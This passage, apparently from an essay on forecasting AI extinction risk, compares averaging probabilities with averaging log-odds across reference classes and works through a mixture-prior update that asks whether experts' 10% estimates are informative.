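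The two overall averages come from the same evidence and the same judgements about plausibility, but they differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the species class. We could reproduce it with a weight of 56% on species, 44% on known threats and nothing on the other classes. Known threats would then contribute less than a thousandth of the total, so halving the weight on species would roughly halve the average.

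The same two weights give a geometric mean of 0.02%, close to his 0.03%. The known threats affect this mean a great deal, and halving the weight on species would divide it by nearly eight.

### When to average probabilities and when to average log-odds

The arithmetic mean is right when exactly one of several figures applies and we don't know which. Suppose a bottle is equally likely to have come from either of two shelves. On one shelf, 10% of the bottles are poisonous, and on the other, 0.1% are. The chance that this bottle is poisonous is (10% + 0.1%)/2, or about 5%. If the safer shelf had only one poisonous bottle in a billion, the chance would still be about 5%, because half the time the bottle comes from the dangerous shelf.

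The geometric mean of odds multiplies n odds together and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging the log-odds. For the two shelves, it gives 1.0%. If the risk on the safer shelf drops to one in a billion, the result falls to 0.001%, and it would be a serious mistake to drink on the basis of that figure.

But averaging log-odds has a property that makes it attractive for combining people's opinions. Suppose two forecasters put a catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%, then both see evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. We can average their opinions before the evidence and update the average, or let each forecaster update and then average:

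| Method | Average first, then update | Update first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 34.7% | 26.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.5% | 9.5% |

With the geometric mean, the order makes no difference, so the group behaves like one person with consistent beliefs. Jaime Sevilla recommended it in 2021 as the default way to pool forecasts, and Freitas-Groff cites him for the method. It also gives weight to a forecaster who has good reasons for a very low figure, whereas the arithmetic mean hardly changes between 0.1% and 0.0001% if someone else has said 10%.

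The shrinkage formula is a weighted geometric mean of odds, since it averages the log-odds of the estimate and the prior. Averaging makes sense for two imperfect measurements of the same quantity, but less sense for two base rates of which at most one is relevant.

Disagreement about the two rules often comes from cases that could fit either. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, knows nothing about the subject and can't tell whom to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other wrong, 5.5% is correct. If both have thought about everything they know and made moderate errors, 3.2% is probably better. The choice hardly matters when the estimates are this close, but it matters much more for reference classes because their base rates are so far apart.

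Reference classes seem more like competing hypotheses about AI than like forecasters' opinions. The rate at which asteroids kill species is what the risk would be if AI belonged with asteroids, and the species figure is what it would be if AI belonged with early humans. Someone unsure which comparison holds should therefore average the probabilities, weighted by how likely each comparison is to hold, so Freitas-Groff's 3.75% is a better summary of his own weights than his 0.03%. AI might also lie somewhere between the classes, which is a reason to give each class a range of possible rates instead of a single one.

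Both rules are easy to abuse. Adding a class with a base rate of 50% and a weight of only 2% keeps the arithmetic mean at or above 1%, whatever the other classes are. The geometric mean can be made very low by adding something almost impossible. For example, Freitas-Groff's list of 16 yearly risks includes the collapse of the vacuum of space, with an upper bound of 1 in 10^660. Entered exactly and weighted equally, that bound would lower the geometric mean by a factor of about 10^40. His published figure isn't affected, presumably because a spreadsheet records such a small number as zero and he replaces zeros with the next-lowest value.

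We should convert yearly rates to risks over the period of interest before averaging them. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The risk over a century is then either 63% or 1%, which averages to 32%. Averaging the rates first gives about 0.5% a year, or 40% over a century. This is too high, because whichever rate applies will apply in every year.

### A mixture prior

An average gives a single probability, but shrinkage also requires a spread. A mixture prior provides a spread by giving each candidate reference class its own bell curve, weighted by the chance that the class is the right one.

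Suppose someone is 90% sure that the natural extinction rate is the right guide to AI and puts the other 10% on a survey of AI researchers. The natural-rate component is centred on 0.0115% and the survey component on 5%, each with an SD of 1 in log-odds. The two figures describe different outcomes and periods, but we ignore this to keep the example simple. Before hearing any arguments, this person's distribution has a median of 0.013% and a mean of 0.7%.

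They then hear the usual 10% estimate, with a noise SD of 2. Each component shrinks the estimate in the ordinary way, giving medians of 0.045% and 5.8%. The weights also change, because by Bayes' theorem a component gains weight if it made the estimate more likely:

new weight ∝ old weight × chance of the estimate under that component

Under each component, estimates should follow a bell curve around its centre, with a variance equal to the prior variance plus the noise variance, 1 + 4 = 5. The SD is therefore about 2.24. A 10% estimate is 6.87 from the natural-rate centre, or 3.1 SDs, and only 0.75 from the survey centre, or 0.33 SDs. Since both curves have the same width, the ratio of their heights at the estimate is

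exp(−0.33²/2) / exp(−3.07²/2) ≈ 107

The estimate is 107 times as likely under the survey component as under the natural-rate component. This changes the weights from 9 to 1 in favour of the natural rate to 9 to 107, so the natural rate's share falls from 90% to about 8%. The combined median is 5.3% and the mean is 7.2%.

Someone who used the natural rate alone would have ended up at 0.045%. Allowing a 10% chance that it was the wrong reference class raised the median more than a hundredfold. Even someone who began with 99% credence in the natural rate would be left with only 48%.

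A mixture has the same effect as a heavy-tailed prior but is easier to inspect, because its weights show how likely the forecaster thought it was that they had chosen the wrong reference class.

The result depends heavily on the noise SD. With a noise SD of 3 instead of 2, a 10% estimate in a safe world is less surprising, and the natural rate keeps 47% of the weight. With a noise SD of 1, it keeps less than 0.01%.

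The example also ignores double counting. If the researchers had already heard the argument behind the 10%, the survey component gets too much weight.

### Estimates that people would have given anyway

The factor of 107 also depends on the assumption that, if the true risk were about 0.01%, people who study the arguments would give estimates near 0.01%, and a 10% estimate would be a rare accident.

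That may be wrong. Stories about clever machines turning on their makers may be so compelling that thoughtful people would reach 10% whether the risk was large or tiny. The estimate would then be equally likely under both components, so the ratio would be 1 instead of 107 and the weights would stay at 90% and 10%. The components wouldn't change either, because the estimate would contain no information about the risk. The person's median would still be 0.013% and their mean 0.7%.

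Most people will think that the truth is somewhere between these extremes. Let u be the chance that the estimate is uninformative, meaning that it comes from a bell curve centred on 10% with an SD of 2 whatever the true risk. The likelihood under each component is then a weighted average of the informative and uninformative cases:

| Chance that the estimate is uninformative (u) | Weight left on the natural rate | Median | Mean |
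|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 16% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 53% | 0.07% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 83% | 0.015% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 90% | 0.013% | 0.7% |

Even a 10% chance that people would have said 10% anyway lets the natural rate keep more than half its weight, because an uninformative argument explains the estimate much better than a three-SD accident does. The distribution has two humps, and the median drops abruptly between the second and third rows because it jumps from the upper hump to the lower one once the lower one holds half the probability. The mean changes more gradually.

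Narayanan and Kapoor's remarks about bias bear on how informative the estimates are, which would matter even if everyone agreed on the reference class. If worried people choose to study AI risk and then mostly talk to each other, their estimates will be high whether the world is safe or dangerous. Low estimates can be uninformative too. Someone who predicts that the world will carry on as usual, whatever the subject, would say 0.1% even in a dangerous world, so their figure should hardly change anyone's estimate.

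With a mixture prior, two people can start with the same reference classes and weights, hear the same estimate, and still end up with means of 7.2% and 0.7%. Their means differ because they disagree about whether people who examined the case for AI catastrophe would have reached a different answer if the danger were not real.

Evidence can bear more directly on that question than on the choice of class. If estimates respond to what AI systems do, for example by falling when tests for dangerous behaviour come out well, they are probably informative. If they stay the same whatever the tests find, u should be high. Three of the worried specialists in the 2023 collaboration lowered their estimates when governments and the public began to take the risk seriously, which is a small sign of responsiveness. But these changes were small compared with the gap between the worried specialists and the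 skeptics, so they are consistent with a wide range of values of u.
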